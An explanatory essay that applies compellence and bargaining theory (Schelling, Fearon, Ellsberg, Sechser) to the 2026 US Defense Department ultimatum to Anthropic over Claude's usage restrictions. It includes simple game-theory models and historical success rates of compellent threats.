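# Bargaining between states and frontier AI labs: when government threats are credible and what labs can commit to

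## What compellence is, and the 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Governments buy these companies' models, including for intelligence and military work, and sometimes want things that the companies would rather not give. To get them, a government can offer money, pass a law or make a threat. Scholars of international relations call a threat meant to make its target act *compellence*. They developed the idea by studying how states threaten one another, and it applies fairly well to companies, though a government has powers over a domestic firm that it lacks over a foreign state.

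In February 2026 the US government made a threat of this kind to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defense officials demanded that Anthropic accept a new contract term, named the punishments for refusing and set a deadline three days away. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out part of its threat. The lawsuits that followed made emails, memoranda and sworn accounts of the key meeting public, so the exchange is unusually easy to reconstruct.

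### Coercion and brute force

The vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In its first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force means seizing a thing, which works if the seizer is strong enough, whatever the owner wants. Coercion means getting the owner to hand it over to avoid pain the coercer can cause, so it depends on the owner's decision. Brute force accomplishes something only when someone uses it, whereas a coercive threat works best when nobody has to carry it out.

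Brute force is also more limited, because it can achieve only what needs no cooperation. A strong man can knock someone out, but to make a prisoner walk to jail he needs a painful hold that he eases as long as the prisoner keeps walking. Officials could perhaps seize an AI company's finished model, but building the next one requires researchers who are willing to do the work.

Compellence also requires that the coercer prefer compliance to punishing the target, and that complying be less bad for the target than the punishment. If a government would rather ruin a company than have it comply, the two have nothing to bargain over.

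Coercion includes deterrence, which uses a threat to keep the target from doing something, and compellence, which uses a threat to make the target do something or stop what it is already doing. Schelling coined "compellence" somewhat reluctantly in the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, because "coercion" also covered deterrent threats and "intimidation" did not focus enough on the desired behavior. He illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road to block another is using deterrence. The blocker can sit still, because the cars collide only if the other driver chooses to drive on. If the other driver threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, that driver is using compellence. This is harder to arrange, because the driver must get up enough speed that only the blocker can prevent the crash, while still leaving the blocker time to pull away. Shoving the parked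 car aside with a bulldozer is brute force.

Compellence differs from deterrence in several practical ways because of who has to move first. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and ideally never has to be carried out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can always put off complying, and the deadline has to leave enough time to comply. A compellent demand is also harder to make clear, since a target told to "cooperate" has to guess how much cooperation is enough, while one told to "stay where you are" does not. Finally, the coercer often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target gives in, so the punishment has to be one that the coercer can bear for a while and can also stop.

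Every coercive offer therefore has three parts: a demand, a threatened punishment, and an assurance that the punishment will not come if the target complies. A target that expects the punishment either way has no reason to comply. The assurance is easy to overlook because in deterrence it is usually implicit. "One more step and I shoot" already implies that standing still is safe. Compellence gives the target more reason to doubt the assurance. Someone ordered by an enemy to move back a mile will wonder whether they will next be ordered to move back another, and Schelling thought that little except a long record of kept promises could settle that doubt in advance.

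Even professionals confuse compellence with brute force. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, reports that a then-new US joint doctrine publication used the first term for what Schelling had called the second. This is partly because the same act can be either, depending on its purpose. A ministry that drops a supplier it distrusts is protecting itself and needs nothing further from the supplier, while one that threatens to drop a supplier unless it signs something is coercing it. The cancelled contract looks the same from the outside in both cases, and much of the later argument about Anthropic is over whether the government was protecting itself or coercing the company.

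### What governments want from a lab

A government may want a lab to provide access to its models, change the terms on which the government uses them, change how they behave, or tighten security. The largest demand is for control, meaning a say over what the company builds and for whom. The complete form of control is nationalization, the transfer of ownership or effective control of a company from private hands to the state.

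Secretary Pete Hegseth made several of these demands in the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered his officials to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Security requirements tend to come earlier, as a condition of doing business. For example, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before a defense agency cleared it for Top Secret work.

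The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about usage restrictions, the terms in a lab's contract or policy that forbid certain uses of its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means, cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and cannot alter a model or shut it down once it runs on the department's systems. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude and wanted Anthropic's agreement to use them and their replacements without exceptions.

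### The contract and the two exceptions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Anthropic's partnership with the data-analysis contractor Palantir. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received contracts with the same ceiling (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*).

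The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare since Claude Gov arrived. According to the district court, the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic the Top Secret clearance. It also approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work, together with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government.

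The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Starting December 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language.

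Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, during those talks, Anthropic's leaders described an exception procedure in which the Pentagon would call the company in real time to ask permission to cross one of its red lines. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026, Anthropic told the court that it had never sought to dictate how the government conducts its missions and had offered contract language disclaiming any such authority. Both accounts could be sincere, because a company may see an exception procedure as flexibility while an officer planning an operation may worry that nobody will answer the call.

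In the AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The order turned the Pentagon's negotiating position, an "all lawful uses" clause, into department policy, so an exception for Anthropic would have been an exception to the secretary's own order.

The argument also became public. In a long January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth promised in a January speech at SpaceX that the department's AI "will not be woke." A dispute over a military operation followed. Angelo relays reports that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and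 that Anthropic had asked Palantir how Claude was used. Palantir passed the question on to the Pentagon. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation as grounds for distrust, but no one disputes that Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

### What each side said it wanted

The Pentagon said it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes." *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, denied any interest in the two uses that worried Anthropic. He wrote that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." He objected to a supplier setting the rules, writing that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding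 how we make operational decisions."

Anthropic said it wanted to keep the military as a customer, with the two restrictions in place. Amodei (2026) explains its reasons most fully in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop, mostly because he thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He allowed that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve their reliability. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

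That example helps explain why the two sides could not agree on wording about mass surveillance even though both disclaimed it. Parnell meant surveillance that the law forbids, while Amodei meant surveillance that, in his view, the law had not caught up with and that "all lawful uses" would permit. They also disagreed about how to guarantee the limit, with the Pentagon offering its word and existing law and Anthropic wanting a term in the contract. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies, and said that Anthropic would help it move to another supplier if it preferred one.

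### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

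Hegseth then gave Anthropic until late afternoon on Friday, February 27, to agree to "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would immediately designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. A supply-chain-risk designation is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which lets agencies exclude that supplier. Congress chiefly had foreign saboteurs in mind when it wrote the power Hegseth later used. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The DPA is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to prioritize or expand production for national defense. The court puts the deadline at 5:00 p.m., but Parnell announced it as 5:01 p.m. Eastern time, which the press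 used.

This was compellence in Schelling's sense, because the restrictions were already in place and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove them. The demand was plain enough, a signature under three words, which a company can produce in three days. Schelling observed that coercers in a hurry have to ask for something the target can do quickly, and may have to accept a pledge now for conduct that comes later. Hegseth named the punishments but left implicit the assurance that they would not follow if Anthropic signed. The court's account of the meeting includes no other promise, such as one that the department would not return with further demands.

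Some officials were already talking about punishment more than a week before the deadline. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, quotes a senior defense official who told the news site Axios then that disentangling Anthropic's tools would be painful and that the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand like this."

The Pentagon sent revised contract language before the deadline. Anthropic rejected it, saying it was "framed as compromise" but included legal wording that would let the military set the safeguards aside at will. On February 26 Amodei published the refusal, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request and that the threats did not change its position. He also called the two main threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was necessary.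 Michael responded on X by calling Amodei a liar with "a God-complex." The leaders of the Senate's armed services and defense spending panels, two from each party, wrote to both sides asking them to keep talking.

### From the refusal to the removal order

President Trump acted first. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 74 minutes before the deadline, he posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." Agencies that relied on Claude, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump also made a new demand, that Anthropic help during the phase-out, and a new threat, that he would otherwise make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow."

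A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic," though Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. He restated the aim as "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and called the decision final. Both he and Trump accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military by using its terms of service to gain a veto over military operations.

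The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The following Monday, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Neither Trump nor Hegseth had cited a statute in his post, and the formal paperwork came later. On March 2 Michael signed a four-page memorandum arguing for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen during the negotiation because the company insisted on terms that would constrain the department beyond what the law required, wanted an approval role, dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He also warned that Anthropic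 could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. He signed two letters to Anthropic, each under a different procurement law, and the company received them on March 4. The talks had not quite ended, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Courts have since split over the designations. In August the district court in California ruled against the designation under one law, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other.

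On March 5 the Pentagon announced that it had officially informed Anthropic of its designation as a supply chain risk, "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The same day, Amodei wrote that the company saw no choice but to challenge the designation in court (2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). He read the Pentagon's letter as much narrower than Hegseth's post, applying to customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department and leaving the vast majority of them unaffected.

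The removal order followed on March 6, according to the copy described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The appeals court also used that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), though the California court dates the order to March 5. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks. Systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, were to come first, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had until the end of the 180 days to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's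 products in their work for the department. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she said she would consider them only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists."

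## A simple model of a government threatening a lab

In the last week of February, Anthropic had to weigh signing against refusing without knowing for certain what the Pentagon would do in either case. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, reduces that problem to a few quantities. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes threats with a game in which the victim, here the lab, can resist or comply, and the threatener, here the government, can accept or punish.

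### When the lab complies

The government first makes a demand and names a punishment. The lab then complies or refuses. Finally, the government decides whether to punish the lab, which it can do even if the lab complied.

Let C be what complying costs the lab. For Anthropic, C covered the surveillance and weapons uses it objected to, along with any loss of trust among its staff and customers. Let H be the harm that the punishment would do. Compared with a world in which nobody made a demand, the lab ends up with one of four results:

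| | Government holds back | Government punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab complies** | −C | −C − H |
| **Lab refuses** | 0 | −H |

The lab chooses the row and the government chooses the column, so the lab has to estimate how likely punishment is. Let p be its estimate if it refuses and q its estimate if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a rational target has to consider both. They count new demands after compliance as a failure of restraint, and H can include those demands too.

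Refusing costs the lab pH on average, and complying costs it C + qH. It therefore complies when C + qH is less than pH, which rearranges to:

C < (p − q)H

The difference p − q is how much the lab lowers its chance of being harmed by complying. When the two are equal, the lab gains nothing by complying, however great the harm. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, illustrates this with the fool in *King Lear*, who gets whipped whether he tells the truth, lies or keeps quiet, and so says what he likes. Since p − q cannot exceed 1, the condition also implies that a lab whose C is greater than H will refuse even a threat it believes completely.

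Many models of bargaining leave q out. As Pauly explains, they assume that punishing is costly, so a coercer that has got its way has no reason to punish. Then q is zero and the lab only has to compare C with pH. This assumption is too generous when the government has other complaints against the lab, or has officials who want to punish it anyway.

Suppose C = 30 and H = 100, in arbitrary units, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The lab's expected loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80 if it refuses and 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 50 if it complies. The lab therefore complies, as the condition predicts, because (0.8 − 0.2) × 100 = 60 is greater than 30.

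Now suppose that the government threatens a punishment 50% harsher, with H = 150. Carrying it out would hurt the government too, so the lab doubts that it will happen, and p drops to 0.4. The lab also begins to suspect that a government prepared to go this far intends to hurt it whether or not it complies, and q rises to 0.3. The lab now expects to lose 60 on average if it refuses and 75 if it complies. The right-hand side of the condition has fallen to (0.4 − 0.3) × 150, or 15, so the lab refuses, although it would have complied under the milder threat.

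The fall in p does most of the damage to the threat. If q had stayed at 0.2, the right-hand side would have been exactly 30 and the lab would have been indifferent, so even a slight loss of faith in the assurance was enough to make it refuse. At these probabilities, the government would need a punishment of more than 300 to make the lab comply.

Slantchev's *Military Threats* describes Ellsberg's "critical risk" as the highest risk of punishment that a target will tolerate before it gives in. In this game the critical risk is q + C/H, which is 0.5 for both threats. The extra harm lowered the lab's tolerance for risk, but the weaker assurance raised it by the same amount. Over the same change, p fell from well above 0.5 to below it.

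### When the government punishes

Once the lab has refused, the government has to decide whether to carry out its threat. Let K be the burden on the government of punishing the lab. For the Pentagon, K included replacing Claude on the systems that used it and defending the decision in court. Let R be what the government gains by punishing the lab rather than backing down. R includes reputation and the avoided audience cost, which is the support a leader loses among voters or others by retreating from a public position. The government punishes a refusal when R is greater than K.

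Reputation can matter more than the dispute itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, points out that a threat can also influence third parties who are watching. If the Pentagon had backed down with Anthropic, it would have encouraged its other AI suppliers to ask for exceptions too, so R was probably large.

K makes threats hard to believe. Ellsberg thought that threats are inherently implausible because carrying one out is usually harmful to the threatener, or even irrational. He named four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or seem irrational. He noted that Hitler seemed irrational because he actually was. In this model, a forfeit raises R.

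Because the lab cannot observe R or K directly, p is its estimate of the chance that R exceeds K. Harsher punishments tend to cost more to carry out, so K rises with H and p falls, as in the second example.

A lab can be wrong about whether a government is willing to punish it. Slantchev uses the word "credible" only for the willingness to carry out a threat, but many scholars use it for the other side's belief in that willingness, which is what "credibility" means here. Hitler was bluffing when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and he succeeded because France did not know that. Britain and France were prepared to fight in 1939, but their willingness did not prevent a war.

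If both sides knew all of these quantities, the government would never carry out a punishment. If R is less than K, the lab would refuse because it knows the government would back down, so the government never makes the threat. If R is greater than K and C is small enough, the lab complies. If C is too large, the lab would refuse and the government would have to choose between incurring K and losing face, so it makes no threat. Slantchev derives the same result for a crisis between two states, assuming that each would rather go without the disputed good than fight for it. The equivalent assumption here is that the government gets no satisfaction from the punishment itself.

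### How a break happens that neither side wants

The February threat did end in punishment, so something in that model was wrong. Fearon (1995) studies the same puzzle for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so two rational governments should prefer to agree in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Instead of agreeing, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20). Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69 or an even $50 each. Fearon calls this range of splits the bargaining range, and it exists because fighting costs them money.

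The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon notes that legal scholars explain expensive lawsuits similarly. A lab and a government that both expect to win in court over a designation have the same problem, and the courts split in Anthropic's case, which suggests that either expectation would have been reasonable.

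Even if the government and the lab agree about the courts, uncertainty about C is enough to cause a break. Suppose, again for illustration, that the government does not know whether it faces a flexible lab, with C = 30, or a stubborn one, with C = 80. It makes the threat from the first example, which can overcome a C of up to 60, so only the flexible lab will give in. The full demand is worth 100 to the government, and a refusal leaves it 50 worse off, however the dispute ends. The government could instead ask for a half-measure that is worth 40 to it and would halve C for either lab. Both labs would accept that.

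If the government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the lab is flexible, the full demand is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50, or 55, compared with 40 for the half-measure. The government therefore makes the full demand and accepts a 30 percent chance of a break. If the lab turns out to be stubborn, both sides are worse off than they would have been with the half-measure, although neither has miscalculated. This is Fearon's trade-off between risk and reward, in which a larger demand brings a side more if the other acquiesces but also makes a fight more likely.

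Stalin got this trade-off wrong in 1939, according to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, when he demanded bases and territory from Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His negotiators spent months trying to find out what the Finns would accept, once going over a map and asking whether they would "perhaps give up this island". Stalin believed Finland would not dare to fight and barely reduced his demands. The Soviet Union won the war that followed and took more land than it had asked for, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died.

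Sechser also concludes that threats may succeed more often against targets with a reputation for stubbornness than against targets that look weak, because a coercer that knows its target is stubborn will ask for less. For a lab, this means a reputation for refusing is most useful before the government has settled on its demand.

The lab can't fix this problem by telling the government how much it minds, because a flexible lab would say the same thing as a stubborn one to get the smaller demand. The government therefore learns nothing from the statement. In July 1914 Russia truthfully told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little.

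The lab has the same trouble estimating the government's K. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude, which implied that losing it would hurt, but he also mentioned the Pentagon's many other vendors, which implied the opposite. He would have had reason to mention them whether or not they were good enough. If a lab concludes from such a conversation that p is 0.4 when the government has already decided to punish a refusal, it will refuse a demand that it would have accepted had it known.

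A breakdown in talks is still unpredictable. *War Is in the Error Term* replies to Fearon that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for conflict, and that explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The 2026 talks may have been closer to agreement than the outcome suggests, since Michael thought a deal was near on the day Anthropic received its designation letters.

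### Signals that cost something

A claim about one's own resolve is informative only if a bluffer would lose too much by making it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can meet this condition. He can sink costs by spending money he can't recover, for example on mobilizing troops. Or he can tie his hands, usually by making a public commitment, so that he will be worse off if he backs down.

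The flexible lab and the stubborn lab show how a sunk cost works. Facing the full demand, the flexible lab complies and loses 50 on average, counting the risk of punishment, while the stubborn lab refuses and loses 80. Suppose either could persuade the government to drop the demand by giving up 60, perhaps by turning down profitable work. This would reduce the stubborn lab's loss but increase the flexible lab's, so a lab that does it must be stubborn. Any amount between 50 and 80 would work, and a sensible lab would give up only just over 50. According to Slantchev, states in Fearon's model likewise spend either the necessary amount or nothing, because spending less leaves doubts and spending more is a waste.

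A sunk cost reveals how a lab feels about the demand without changing those feelings. A lab that has thrown away 60 still compares C with (p − q)H as before. Tying hands does change the calculation. Suppose a government would lose K = 50 by punishing the lab and R = 30 by backing down, so it would rather back down. If it announces a deadline on television and would lose another 40 in embarrassment by letting the deadline pass, R rises to 70 and the government will punish. A lab that understands this should raise its estimate of p.

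Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that Schelling offered the idea in the 1950s as a way for the United States to convince others that it would go to war for distant allies. An extreme version is to remove the option of backing down. Slantchev warns that this is useful only if the other side sees it happen. Otherwise the other side keeps pushing because it believes the threatener can still back down.

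Labs can also tie their hands, most simply by publicly promising to refuse. Complying would then break the promise and anger staff and customers, which raises C. Hand-tying is risky when both sides do it. Suppose a public deadline raises p from 0.8 to 0.95. The threat can then overcome a C of up to 75, so a lab with C = 30 should comply. But if the lab has meanwhile published a refusal, and taking it back would add 50 to C, its C is now 80. It refuses, and the government, whose hands are also tied, punishes it.

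Something like this happened in February, when the Pentagon announced its deadline and Amodei published Anthropic's refusal. After that, almost any compromise on the contract language would have looked like a retreat by one side. Anthropic's willingness to lose its Pentagon contract was a weaker signal than it might seem, at least in Fearon's terms. Anthropic would lose the money only if the talks failed, so the loss was not a sunk cost.

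*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which audience costs grow as long as the public confrontation lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Observable differences in military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both sides took them into account when deciding whether to enter it. If this also holds for companies, the Pentagon's enormous size advantage mattered less than one would expect once the dispute became public. A lab that uses its safety promises to help recruit researchers also has a demanding audience in those researchers.

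In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders go public despite the danger because they do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs. Tying hands carries a higher risk of war, but the other side gives way often enough to make up for it. Leaders in the model never bluff, which Fearon admits is puzzling, since real leaders sometimes do. Cebul and colleagues also mention research suggesting that audience costs may be poor signals, which would be a reason to treat the increases in R and C as guesses about the participants' thinking.

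Some actions both signal resolve and change a state's incentives to carry out its threat. Slantchev observes that moving troops does both, because it costs money and improves the state's prospects in the war it is threatening. A government could do the same by installing a rival lab's model before the deadline. The expense would show that the government is serious, and the replacement would make the original lab easier to drop.

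### Outside options

An outside option is what a party gets if there is no agreement. For a lab this is mostly its other customers, and for a government it is the next best supplier. Sechser compares an outside option to the trial that takes place if a lawsuit isn't settled. Both sides usually settle, but the one with less to fear from a trial gets better terms.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. When both sides measure their gains in money and neither is the better negotiator, the rule gives each side the value of its fallback and splits the rest equally. If a contract creates a surplus of 100 and each side's fallback is worth 20, then 60 remains to be split, and the lab and the government each get 20 plus 30, or 50.

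If a rival supplier then offers the government something worth 60, only 20 is left to share. The lab gets its fallback of 20 plus half of what is left, or 30, and the government gets 70. The rival's offer has reduced the lab's payoff by 20, even though the rival has not sold anything yet.

A threat works by making the lab's fallback worse. Suppose a supply-chain-risk designation would scare away enough customers to reduce the lab's fallback from 20 to −20. There is again 60 to share, but the lab gets only −20 plus half of that, or 10. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining over trade, since both sides do better with a deal than with the worst outcome. In extortion, though, the government creates the worst outcome itself, and the lab has to believe that the government will impose the designation if the talks fail and won't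 if they succeed.

The rival supplier also makes the threat easier to believe. When the punishment is dropping the lab, a large part of K is the loss of its product, so an alternative worth 40 more to the government reduces K by 40. Suppose R is 40 and K would be 60 without the rival, so the government would back down. The rival reduces K to 20, and the government punishes instead. This does not apply to a punishment that would force the lab to keep supplying its model, because the government would still rely on the product.

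A lower K may also lead the government to demand more. In the example of the flexible and stubborn labs, the full demand was the better gamble only if the government thought the lab was more than 60 percent likely to be flexible. If the rival reduces the cost of a refusal from 50 to 10, and the demand is still worth as much to the government, that threshold falls to about 45 percent. Sechser finds that militarily stronger coercers likewise make riskier demands, so they may be no more likely to get their way without a fight.

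But the rival also makes the original lab less worth threatening. A deal with the original lab used to add 60 to what the two sides could get separately, and now it adds only 20. A government that only wanted a good model without restrictions could buy from the rival, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon do that. The Pentagon's decision to threaten a designation on top of leaving suggests that it cared a good deal about R, especially about what other suppliers would conclude.

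It is harder to say how good the department's outside option was. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon showed that there was a willing supplier. But the department allowed itself a six-month phase-out with room for exemptions, so its fallback was apparently worth much less in March than it would be by the autumn, and K was correspondingly higher. The fallback also depends on what rival labs will sign. If every other lab had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth's many vendors would have been little use to him in this dispute.

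### Where the model strains

The game has two players, each with a single set of preferences, but the US government and Anthropic are each made up of people who want different things. Fearon and Slantchev both make the same assumption about states, though Fearon acknowledges that audience costs do not really fit it, because they depend on a leader who answers to somebody else. In the 2026 dispute, Trump acted before Hegseth's deadline expired, and Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth had signed the designation. These men had different values of R and K. Anthropic needed to estimate the chance that at least one of them would punish it, which raises both p and q. Labs have similar divisions, since investors may want to settle on terms that would make researchers resign.

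The ultimatum format is also too rigid. Sechser concedes that it doesn't let the target make a counteroffer, whereas real negotiators routinely do. The Pentagon sent revised wording both before and after the deadline.

A more serious difficulty is that C may not be comparable with money. Testing, a delay or a narrower list of permitted uses might settle Amodei's doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons, but he objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. If no payment would make up for giving way on that principle and no punishment would outweigh it, C is in effect greater than any H and the condition can never hold. Hegseth's refusal to let a supplier have a veto looks like a similar stand on the government's side.

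Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can usually add side payments, link issues or take turns. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne. In theory the candidates could have alternated, but no one at home would have accepted it. He suspects that politics of this sort is usually why an issue seems impossible to divide. This explanation is plausible for the veto, since two organizations that agreed on almost every actual use of Claude should have been able to agree on wording. It is less convincing for surveillance, where the government was asking Anthropic to give up something it says it exists to protect.

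Finally, people under threat do not always calculate in this way. Sechser cites experiments in which people reject offers they consider insultingly low, even though this leaves them with less money. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) describes how John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, concluded that the only rational policy for the United States was to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack first. Neither country attacked the other in four decades of hostility. Schelling, though known as a game theorist, had conceded by 1960 that nobody could work out by pure deduction how people behave in such contests, and that some of the answers would have to come from observing them.

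## How often compellent threats have worked

Political scientists have studied how people behave under threat mainly by collecting past threats and counting how many worked, and for decades they concentrated on deterrence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) notes that security articles published between 1960 and 2006 used "deterrence" or "deterrent" in their titles 152 times, and "compellence" or "compellent" four times. He therefore built a dataset of 210 compellent threats between states. In 87 of them, or 41.4 percent, the threatening state got the main substance of its demands.

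### What counts as a case

A case needs an explicit demand by one state, the challenger, that another state change something material, backed by a threat of military force. China's 1950 warning to American forces to stay south of the 38th parallel, the line dividing Korea, does not qualify because the troops had not yet crossed it and had nothing to reverse. Sechser also leaves out threats made during a war, demands that were only implied, and cases in which a state seized something and then demanded that the owner accept the loss, since the owner could comply by doing nothing. Each new threat of force starts a new case, so a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts once because a single threat backed all of them.

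The dataset includes insincere threats. Some leaders were bluffing, and others may have planned to attack whatever the target did, but the target could not know this at the time. A threat does not need a deadline to be included. Schelling thought compellence was pointless without one, but Sechser found that challengers rarely set one explicitly because leaders like to keep their options open. Hegseth's 5:01 p.m. deadline was therefore unusual.

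The 41.4 percent success rate counts only threats after which the target complied voluntarily and in full. Partial concessions and victories by force count as failures. Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, so that threat failed, even though the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out. Sechser records victories by force under a separate variable to keep them apart from coercion. He includes only threats against states, so the ultimatum to Anthropic would not qualify. By his scoring, it would be a failure because Anthropic did not sign.

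### Which threats succeeded

Sechser compares success rates for several kinds of challenger:

| Kind of threat | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger outspent the target militarily | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| All other cases | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilized troops or made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
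| Challenger did neither | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |
| Democratic challenger | 26 of 65 | 40.0% |
| Non-democratic challenger | 61 of 145 | 42.1% |

The results for military spending and nuclear weapons are the opposite of what most people would expect. Sechser suspects that fear of further demands gives targets an extra reason to resist powerful challengers. Weak states also probably make threats only when their prospects are unusually good, whereas strong states can take more chances. The results come from simple two-way comparisons, as Sechser warns, and cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

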